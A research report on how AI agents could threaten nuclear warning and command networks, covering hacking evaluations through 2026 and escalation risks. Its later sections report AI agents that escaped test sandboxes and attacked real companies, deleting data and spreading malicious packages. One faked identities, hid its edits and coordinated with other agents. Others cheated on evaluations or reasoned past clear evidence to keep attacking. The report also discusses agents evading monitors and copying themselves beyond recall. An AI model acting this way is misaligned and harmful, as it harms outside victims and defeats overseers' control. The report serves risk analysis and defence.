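It is also unclear who was responsible. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft had identified three Chinese groups exploiting the flaws and was still investigating other attackers. This is good evidence about the campaign as a whole, but it doesn't establish which of the three groups, if any, breached the NNSA.

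SharePoint flaws also let intruders into the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*, Eberly dates the breach to July 2025 and writes that the attackers reportedly reached only IT systems. Other reports put the breach in August. The trade publication CSO reported that the intruder was foreign, according to a summary by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

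None of these accounts describes anyone reaching a warning sensor, a command link or a weapon, but a breach of a business network can still do military harm. The Defense Science Board warned that through earlier thefts of design information from the Pentagon and its contractors, adversaries had learned how American forces use their equipment, including which processes people control and which run automatically.

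### Old equipment and new

Age has given nuclear systems some protection against intrusion. In 2016 the US military was still sending messages to its nuclear forces through a 1970s computer system that read eight-inch floppy disks. Few hackers know such machines well, and many of the machines connect to little else. NNSA officials told GAO in 2023 that older warhead designs contain little computing that is at risk, but that designs due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

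Keeping the old equipment also carries risks. Spare parts and people who understand the machines run out, and old computers seldom keep the records that would help someone notice an intruder. They also fail without being attacked, as the chip did in 1980.

Digital replacements give operators faster and more flexible tools, but they contain far more software and therefore more potential flaws. Defenders and attackers can now both use AI models to find many of these flaws. Commercial parts are cheaper and easier to replace, but the military does not control their supply chains. The Defense Science Board reported widespread counterfeit parts in military systems and noted that manufacturers typically built the processors overseas. Sharing a satellite or network between nuclear and conventional forces saves money but adds users and connections.

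AI assistance would add slightly different risks. American early-warning systems now use fixed rules, so engineers can in principle trace why a signal set off an alarm. That is much harder with a trained model, and staff might not be able to tell tampering from an ordinary mistake. A model that combines reports from many sources also needs a connection to each of them, and busy officers may check its summary less carefully than they would check the reports. But AI could also help defenders spot strange activity in a network that no human team has time to watch.

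In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers caught the errors by checking sensor data that reached them without passing through the main computers. These cases suggest that any upgrade should be judged partly by whether it keeps such a route. A modern system that kept one could be safer than the old system, but sending all the data through a single combined display would remove that check.

### How far does isolation protect these networks?

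The usual reassurance is that the most important nuclear systems are not connected to the internet, so an intruder who breaks into an office network has no path to the warning display or the launch order, even if those have flaws. The 2020 breach gives this argument some support, since the malware spread through a very large number of networks but, according to the department, reached only business networks at the NNSA.

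The Defense Science Board also emphasized isolation. It judged that protecting every military system against top-tier attackers was unaffordable, and proposed separating a small conventional force from everything else. The force might include 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds, none of which would serve both nuclear and conventional missions. The board accepted that forces cut off from the supporting networks would be slightly less capable when there was no cyber threat.

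But the same task force denied that anyone could certify a complex system as free of flaws, and wrote that there will "never be a test that demonstrates or proves the security of a ...". Testers who try a thousand attacks without success learn only about those attacks. An engineer who loads a bridge with 40 tonnes can infer that it will probably carry 30, but testers can't make the same kind of inference about software because its behaviour can change abruptly. The task force pointed out that altering a few critical bits could make a weapon useless, while altering millions in a less important part of the software might have only a limited effect.

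Isolation has also failed in practice. In 2008 an infected flash drive significantly compromised the Pentagon's classified networks. Beginning in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence captured every keystroke from 16 electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, even though the typewriters were not part of any computer network. The Americans learned of the operation only from another country's intelligence service.

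People can break the separation between systems without an enemy's involvement. In 1979, test software crossed into NORAD's live display by mistake. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) opened an inquiry into the processing of classified information on unapproved computer systems at an NNSA laboratory. The notice only began the investigation, so it does not establish what happened.

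Isolation probably keeps out most intruders, including an AI agent that can reach only internet-connected systems. It is much less dependable against a state that has years to work and access to suppliers or insiders. Many launch-adjacent systems are also not fully isolated, because they have to exchange data with ordinary military networks to be useful.

### Secrecy and the missing countries

The most relevant results are secret. In June 2025 the DoD Inspector General completed an evaluation of whether the military could keep control of its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack. The public can see only the title, *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), and a notice that no redacted version is available. Eligible Receiver is also still partly classified. Michael Sare, who led the NSA team, was among those pressing for its release two decades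 later, and told Martelle he was surprised that it had not been fully declassified.

This secrecy skews what outsiders know. An agency can admit that it manages its office networks poorly without revealing much, but it would almost certainly classify a demonstration that someone could enter a warning system. It might also classify a test in which the attackers failed. The absence of a public case is therefore weak evidence that these systems are secure. Governments may also be unaware of intrusions, since the Defense Science Board observed that successful ones had often gone unnoticed for a year or more.

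Nearly everything on the public record is about American systems. Congress pays auditors to look for weaknesses and publish many of their findings, and no other nuclear-armed state is known to release comparable audits of its nuclear networks. This can make American systems look weaker than those of other states, when the difference may only be in how much is published.

The public record on Russia and China contains expert opinion but hardly any official evidence. Russian specialists disagree about how serious the cyber threat to nuclear command systems is, and Chinese specialists have expressed concern about it. Both discussions appear in *Entanglement* (2017), a collection of essays by Russian and Chinese authors that James Acton edited for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Neither government has published test results that would let outsiders judge whether the concern is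 justified.

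## How good are AI agents at breaking into computer systems?

An attacker who could find new software flaws ranked above the bottom tiers of the Defense Science Board's 2013 scale. By late 2026, the best AI agents could find unknown flaws in well-protected commercial software, work out how to exploit them, and take over a small simulated network without human guidance. They were much less reliable at avoiding detection, and no public test has tried one against anything like a missile-warning system.

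Agents are better at some of these abilities than others. Some of the evidence comes from AI companies, which know their models best but also have products to sell. The rest comes from outside evaluators and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### Finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair their own software first. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, judged the model less impressive at finding software flaws than at exploiting them.

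The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. These advantages are still important because people have to check whatever a model reports.

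OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a harder test, in which the security company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, or 38%, while its predecessor solved 34. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had expected to be easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, so Irregular's ratings only roughly matched how hard the challenges were for the model. The total slightly overstates Astra's skill at finding new flaws, because some challenges could be solved with a flaw that was already known.

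Newer models have probably improved on this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, from September, matched or beat its predecessor across the company's internal cyber tests. Anthropic reported a further gain in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Turning a flaw into access

An attacker who knows about a software flaw still has to work out how to exploit it, and Mythos Preview clearly stood out at this. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of this skill, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

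OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most striking result since then. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra broke into the public version after another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

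Partly because of these results, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and OpenAI allowed long runs with web access, while Irregular's tests had no public internet. OpenAI also reports successes without saying how many targets it tried. Its results are good evidence that such a break-in is possible, but Irregular's are a better guide to how often one succeeds.

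Scores on older benchmarks are somewhat suspect. Astra got 100% on a set of 41 known browser flaws, but OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the score. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it remembered. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Memory can't fully explain Astra's results, though. OpenAI also tested it on 20 flaws that became public after its training data ended, and it still did far better than its predecessor. It also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

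### Carrying an operation through a network

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how the model performed on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network built by AISI. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Testers gave the model a goal and a foothold in the network, and it worked alone from there. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

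A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is better evidence of progress. That network includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part, so its attempts showed little about whether it could handle the rest.

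Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these would cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on how many the model writes rather than reads. Results were still improving at the limit, so an attacker who spent more would probably do better.

Irregular has a separate set of ten long scenarios that test whether a model can plan an operation, adapt and recover from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts, up from 27% for its predecessor, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Across all of Irregular's tests, each success cost roughly a third as much as with the predecessor, assuming equal prices per token.

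AISI acknowledges that its test networks were small and weakly protected, that nobody was defending them, and that models were not penalised for setting off alarms. It says it is building versions with active defences, but it appears to have published no results from them by the end of November 2026.

### Staying unnoticed

Evading detection is the ability with the weakest results and the least evidence. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, against 51% for its predecessor, though it had improved almost everywhere else. The figure is rough because it comes from part of a set of only 22 short challenges. The longer an intruder stays in a monitored network, the more chances it has to make a mistake. If it had to get past five such challenges, each with an independent 52% chance of success, it would get past all of them about 4% of the time.

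Real attacks show a similar pattern. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports Google's view that AI attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. This evidence is biased because investigators mostly study intruders they have caught, and a quieter agent might never be counted.

Noisy intrusions are easier to detect, so they are less likely to lead to years of undetected spying. This is less reassuring in a nuclear setting, where discovering an intruder can frighten the country whose systems were breached.

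### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and stepped in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

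Reports of attackers using AI agents became more frequent in the autumn of 2026. These are separate from the cases in which agents strayed out of tests and acted against real people and organisations, as happened to AISI. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a financially motivated attacker whose agents collected thousands of login details belonging to other organisations in under six hours. A month later, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered a security company's analysis of three campaigns that AI had run or assisted.

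The Swiss government then confirmed its first five cases of attackers using AI agents. Four of the attacks succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The true success rate may be lower than four in five, because a government is more likely to learn of an attack that worked.

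The case Google reported, from mid-November, involved the least human participation. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* identifies France as the target and quotes Google on a shift towards intrusions "at machine speed". Google calls the intrusion "fully automated" because it ran without the hackers once they had deployed the system.

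The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that an intruder at an internet provider reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft investigated the attack and linked it to the tool seen in the campaign against Japan. The attack was "AI-assisted", so people may have directed much of it.

These cases show that both criminals and states now use agents, and that agents can break into real-world networks. None is known to have involved a nuclear warning or command system. The published accounts also give little detail about how well defended the victims were, which would be the most useful thing to know.

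### The pace of improvement

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

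Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI's six longest tasks would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to measure the limit of its abilities.

The exact figures are uncertain. Human experts have been timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimated the times for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, so the results understate what the models can do. But leaving out any single model only moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from separate tests of general programming by METR, a research non-profit.

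The leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed models. In July 2026 AISI found that the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap has held, open-weight models caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra, a closed model, refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for its predecessor, and it has further safeguards behind those refusals. Open-weight models weaken the protection that companies can offer by controlling access, because a company can't monitor or cut off someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

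### What defenders gain

Organisations can use agents to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Anthropic's programme that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division found ways to strengthen some of its most thoroughly tested code. AISI tried several models on a copy of its own research platform, and each found something worth fixing. This suggests that an organisation doesn't need the most restricted model to benefit.

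AI can also help defenders once an intruder is inside. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. The last two uses matter more as attacks speed up, since few human teams could investigate and stop an intrusion within 13 minutes.

Defenders have some built-in advantages. They can search their own source code openly and for as long as they like. If a military system is secret, they may be the only ones who have its code. AI developers have also tried to give defenders a head start. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defensive work to follow. Anthropic offers its latest model to the public as Fable 5.2, with safeguards against misuse, and lets only approved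 organisations use the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2.

The curl result is weak evidence that repeated searching may eventually use up the flaws that a given generation of models can find. Astra's success against a mature browser and operating system a few months later suggests that the next generation will find more. An attacker also needs only one flaw that the defender has missed or hasn't yet repaired. Repairing an office computer may take an afternoon, but nuclear equipment takes longer because engineers have to be sure that a change won't stop a genuine warning or order from getting through. Old machines may have no manufacturer left to write the repair. The same models could therefore make commercial networks safer well before they do much to protect the oldest parts of NC3.

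### Would these abilities carry over to nuclear networks?

Nobody outside government can directly measure how well AI agents can break into nuclear early-warning systems. The closest public test is probably "Cooling Tower", a small simulated industrial network with no defenders, which is very different from a missile-warning centre.

Isolation is the biggest obstacle. AISI's agents started with a foothold, but gaining one in a network with no outside connection may require physical presence, help from an insider or years of preparation. AI speeds up the technical work much more than the rest. If an operation took four years to obtain access and one year of technical work, an agent that did the technical work instantly would shorten it by only a fifth. An agent inside an isolated network might also be cut off from the large computers that frontier models run on, and from anyone who could correct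 its mistakes.

Unfamiliar equipment offers less protection than it used to. OpenAI also tested Astra on 262 compiled programs derived from private software. Without the source code, Astra worked out how 99.2% of them functioned within four tries, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor. However, it had a copy of each program and could run it freely, which an outsider normally can't do with classified software. Models also presumably learn less about a custom-built military computer than about a popular browser, and they can't practise on a machine they have never seen. Secrecy therefore still helps, but a shortage of people who understand an old or obscure program no longer reliably protects it.

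The test results apply much more directly to the ordinary networks around the nuclear enterprise. Contractors, suppliers and agencies use commercial software on connected computers, and human hackers had entered business networks at the NNSA before agents were this capable. Agents make such intrusions cheaper and let more people carry them out. A breach of these networks could start an alarming investigation, but it wouldn't put a false missile on a warning display. Launch-adjacent systems that are only partly isolated fall in between.

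AI agents may change who can attack sooner than they change what attackers can reach. They give a criminal group some of a state's technical skill, but not its network of insiders or its patience. The criminals in the 2026 cases were already using that skill.

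## Could an AI agent enter such a network without anyone ordering it?

An AI agent might enter a nuclear network that nobody had told it to enter. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that during a crisis or war, autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" sensitive parts of an adversary's strategic networks and provoke escalation. The warning is one sentence in a long paper mostly about robots and automated command, and the paper gives no estimate of likelihood. The paper generally uses "autonomous" to mean older software that follows hand-written rules. Today's agents choose their own steps, so the warning applies better to them than to the tools of 2019.

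### What autonomy adds

Ordinary state hacking also reaches unintended targets. Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, infected computers in several other countries, but it could do only what its programmers had written. When people carry out an intrusion by hand, someone can notice that a server belongs to a missile-warning unit, stop, and ask a superior what to do. An agent pauses only if its operators built in a way to do so and it recognises when it should.

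Agents also make intrusions cheaper, so states will probably attempt more of them. If each operation against a military network had a 1 in 1,000 chance of straying into a nuclear-related system, a hundred operations would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one such entry, and a thousand would have about a 63% chance. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows that agents could be less likely than people to stray on each operation and still stray more often overall.

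An agent could enter a nuclear network without orders if its conventional target turns out to have nuclear connections, if it misjudges its limits or surroundings, or if its operators can no longer direct or recall it. These causes can overlap, but the evidence for each is very different.

### A conventional target with nuclear connections

An intelligence service might send an agent to disrupt the communications of an enemy's troops. Because of entanglement, some of the same equipment may also carry nuclear orders, so the agent could do exactly what it was told and still end up inside NC3. If the enemy mistook this for preparation for a nuclear attack, the result would be inadvertent escalation. Human hackers could cause it in the same way.

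Operators can only tell an agent to stay out of the nuclear systems they know about. The United States, Russia and China have presumably spent decades learning which of their rivals' networks matter for nuclear war. Smaller states know less, and criminals may not care. Even a well-informed service would have gaps in its knowledge because, as Shanahan points out, official descriptions of the American system omit a great many of its connections. Agents are also useful partly because they find routes their operators hadn't thought of, and operators can't easily check those routes in advance.

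This scenario depends on states sending agents against military networks with little supervision. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, reported no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed later that year came closer, but people still chose the targets. Governments would hide such deployments, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that there are none. The agent would also need a path from the conventional target to the nuclear system. Such a path is fairly plausible for launch-adjacent systems that exchange data with ordinary military networks, and much less plausible for isolated ones.

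A careful government might keep people in charge of every important step in peacetime. In a war, it would have more targets and less time, which would give it more reason to let agents work alone just when a mistake would be most dangerous.

### Agents that left their tests in 2026

The evidence that agents misjudge their limits is much better. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this disclosure led the company to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in a set of runs that the first search had missed. A later, much wider search found no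 others as serious.

In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to find a hidden piece of data. The security company Irregular had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the real internet. The models behaved differently once they got there:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.
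- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Over about an hour, 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's network.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet around it was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.
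- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic considered the first case the most harmful, partly because the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. By the end of July the company had managed to contact two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

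AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at one hacking challenge. In ten of these attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. Nine of the ten came from Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

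In the worst attempt, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when an alert about unusual traffic exposed it. AISI stopped everything within an hour, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the agents from succeeding.

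None of the disclosed cases involved a nuclear system.

### What the developers concluded

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The company had given the models false information about their surroundings, and it thought they had acted on a reasonable mistake. In September, after a longer investigation, it instead blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

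Anthropic based the change largely on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Apparently the model could interpret the evidence, but did so less accurately when the correct answer would have meant stopping.

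The research model that stopped by itself usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same behaviour in simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. In Anthropic's simulations, newer Claude models took the most harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models always said first, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so these results may not predict how they would behave on a real network.

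Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. In AISI's case, an agent did work with other agents and try to hide what it had done, but in order to finish its task. An agent with no goal involving nuclear weapons could still end up in a nuclear network if it was given a difficult task and found a way to complete it that passed through that network.

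### Does this carry over to nuclear networks?

The incidents are good evidence that agents can cross boundaries their operators thought were secure, but much weaker evidence that an agent could enter a warning centre without being ordered to. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults. Only OpenAI's models are known to have broken out of isolation, and getting out of a test environment onto the internet is very different from getting into a military network with no outside connection.

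The two sets of tests also give very different rates. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five. Anthropic counted every run that might have had internet access, across many tasks and models, while AISI counted attempts at one hard challenge with internet access. AISI had also misconfigured some of those attempts, which made the challenge seem impossible without going out of bounds. Some agents used what others had left behind, so the attempts weren't fully independent. Neither rate is a useful estimate for a military agent, which would have a different task and surroundings.

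The developers had switched off the filters that stop the public from using these models for hacking, and Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because a state that wanted an agent to attack a network would also have to remove such filters or build a model without them. It would then need its own way of telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one, which is harder than blocking all attacks.

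Clear orders about which systems are off limits would probably help. Anthropic's instructions hadn't specified this, and when researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A military agent would presumably also know it was operating in the real world, which would remove the excuse Mythos 5 relied on. But the agent could still repeat Opus 4.7's mistake of recognising that a system was real and assuming it was a permitted target.

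False information from the operators is the closest parallel to the nuclear case. Anthropic mistakenly told its models that they had no internet access, and a military operator might mistakenly tell an agent that a network was purely conventional. The agent would then have to notice the mistake from what it found and give up its task, which Mythos 5 was poor at doing. The model's reasoning could also mislead people or software checking it. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

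### An agent nobody can call back

Dubber and Lazar consider a more extreme failure, in which a government loses control of an agent altogether. They argue that states will build such agents to threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water supplies. A small state might want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate on its own if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the network. Fear of falling behind would push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly. A military robot that escaped control would soon run out of fuel or ammunition, but a software agent could copy itself onto other people's computers. Its operators would have to find every copy to be sure of stopping it.

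Dubber and Lazar's argument depends on agents being able to spread and keep running without help. They accept that spreading a large model over distant computers would make it slower and easier to notice, but they regard this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. They answer the objection that agents are too fragile by citing WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple worms that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. Some object that defenders would notice such large files moving, but the pair point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that went undetected.

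Neither answer fully resolves the objection. A worm of a few hundred kilobytes runs on almost any computer, and stolen data doesn't have to run at all, but a frontier model needs specialised and expensive hardware. An uncontrolled agent would also have to keep finding computers to run on, hold to its goal for months and resist its makers' efforts to shut it down. Early agents would probably fail at one of these. Dubber and Lazar are also writing about civilian infrastructure, and an isolated nuclear network would be one of the hardest places for a self-copying agent to enter.

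Operators could lose control much more simply, without the agent copying itself or rebelling. Messages between an agent and its operators can reveal its presence, so a state might build a spying agent to work for long periods without contact. Horowitz and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for unmanned vehicles: cutting the radio link closes off some ways for an enemy to take over the vehicle, but the operators can no longer recall it. If a crisis began while an agent was out of contact, a government that wanted to call off the operation might have no way to stop it.

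Keeping a link open is also dangerous, because someone else might seize it. Horowitz and colleagues worry that a third country could take over one side's autonomous system during a war and use it to attack targets that side had been avoiding. An off switch could help the operators, but they would need to prevent an enemy from using it first.

### Why the victim might not believe it

A country that found a stray agent in its warning network would have little reason to believe that nobody had sent it. The agent might have worked for days to get in. If it had also invented identities and cleaned up after itself, as AISI's agent did, the intrusion would look like the work of an intelligence service.

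The government that ran the agent would say the intrusion was an accident, but it would probably say the same if it had ordered it. Suppose the victim initially puts the chance that the entry was unintended at 20%. If governments always claim an accident when they didn't order the intrusion, and do so 90% of the time when they did, the claim raises that chance only to about 22%. Publishing the agent's orders and records would be stronger evidence, but it would also expose the government's methods and the flaws it relied on, and the victim might suspect a forgery. Admitting the intrusion before the victim found it would be more convincing, since a government planning an attack would have little reason to do so.

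The 2026 investigations show that the question is hard even for honest investigators with full access. Anthropic had all of its models' written reasoning and could replay their runs, yet after six weeks it gave a different explanation from its first. A week after discovering its own incident, AISI still could not say when its agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. A government that found an agent during a crisis might have only hours to investigate, and its only evidence would be the traces on its own machines.

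A government that accepted the explanation would still not be entirely reassured, because it would know that a cyber weapon inside its nuclear network had escaped its rival's control.

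## How could a false or altered warning raise the risk of nuclear use?

A warning system gives people evidence that an attack may be under way, but it cannot prove it. They decide how far to believe the evidence, usually within minutes and with some prior idea of how likely an attack is. An intruder can affect that judgement by altering the evidence or by making people suspect that someone has altered it. At this point it makes little difference whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, because the officer at the screen sees the same thing.

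There appears to be no public record of anyone falsifying data in a nuclear warning system. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, that nobody had yet seen a cyberattack with nuclear effects. An intrusion could still have gone unnoticed, or a government could have kept it secret. The case for this danger therefore rests on theory, intrusions into other systems, and how people have behaved in false alarms and war games.

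### False alarms, false all-clears and lost trust

In the worst case, a false alarm causes leaders to retaliate for an attack that isn't happening. They are more likely to raise the alert level or disperse missiles, and the other side may notice and respond.

A false all-clear hides an attack that is under way. An empty screen gives no leader a reason to launch missiles, so the danger is less obvious and comes mostly from what each side expects beforehand. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, gives the example of an attacker who tries to blind an opponent's early-warning system just before striking its nuclear forces. A government that thought it could do this might be more willing to strike first. Its opponent, fearing this, might not feel safe even when its screens showed no attack.

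Staff can lose trust in warning data even without a convincing false alarm or false all-clear. If they suspect that some of the data are wrong but can't tell which, they hesitate to act on a warning or to rely on its absence. In 2018 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, repeated a warning from the Defense Science Board that a successful cyberattack could make commanders doubt their information and their control over their own forces.

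The people who run the American system expect some errors even without an intruder. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Peter Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored set of official procedures from 2011, which provide both for false reports and for real events that operators fail to report. The balance between detecting events and producing spurious reports is adjustable, but according to the procedures the potential for spurious reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes objects that the same document repeatedly requires "unambiguous" information. He argues that real information is normally degraded, and that designing a system on the assumption that it won't be is often misleading, "if not delusional".

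### Why the victim may not know

If a missile destroys a radar, the radar's owner knows that someone has attacked it, but the owner may not recognize a cyberattack. As Acton points out, a well-designed cyberattack can make lost data look like a malfunction, or can supply false data while the equipment appears to work normally.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed. While it damaged Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, the monitoring equipment showed operators falsely reassuring readings. The operators knew that machines were failing, but the false readings made it harder to find out why.

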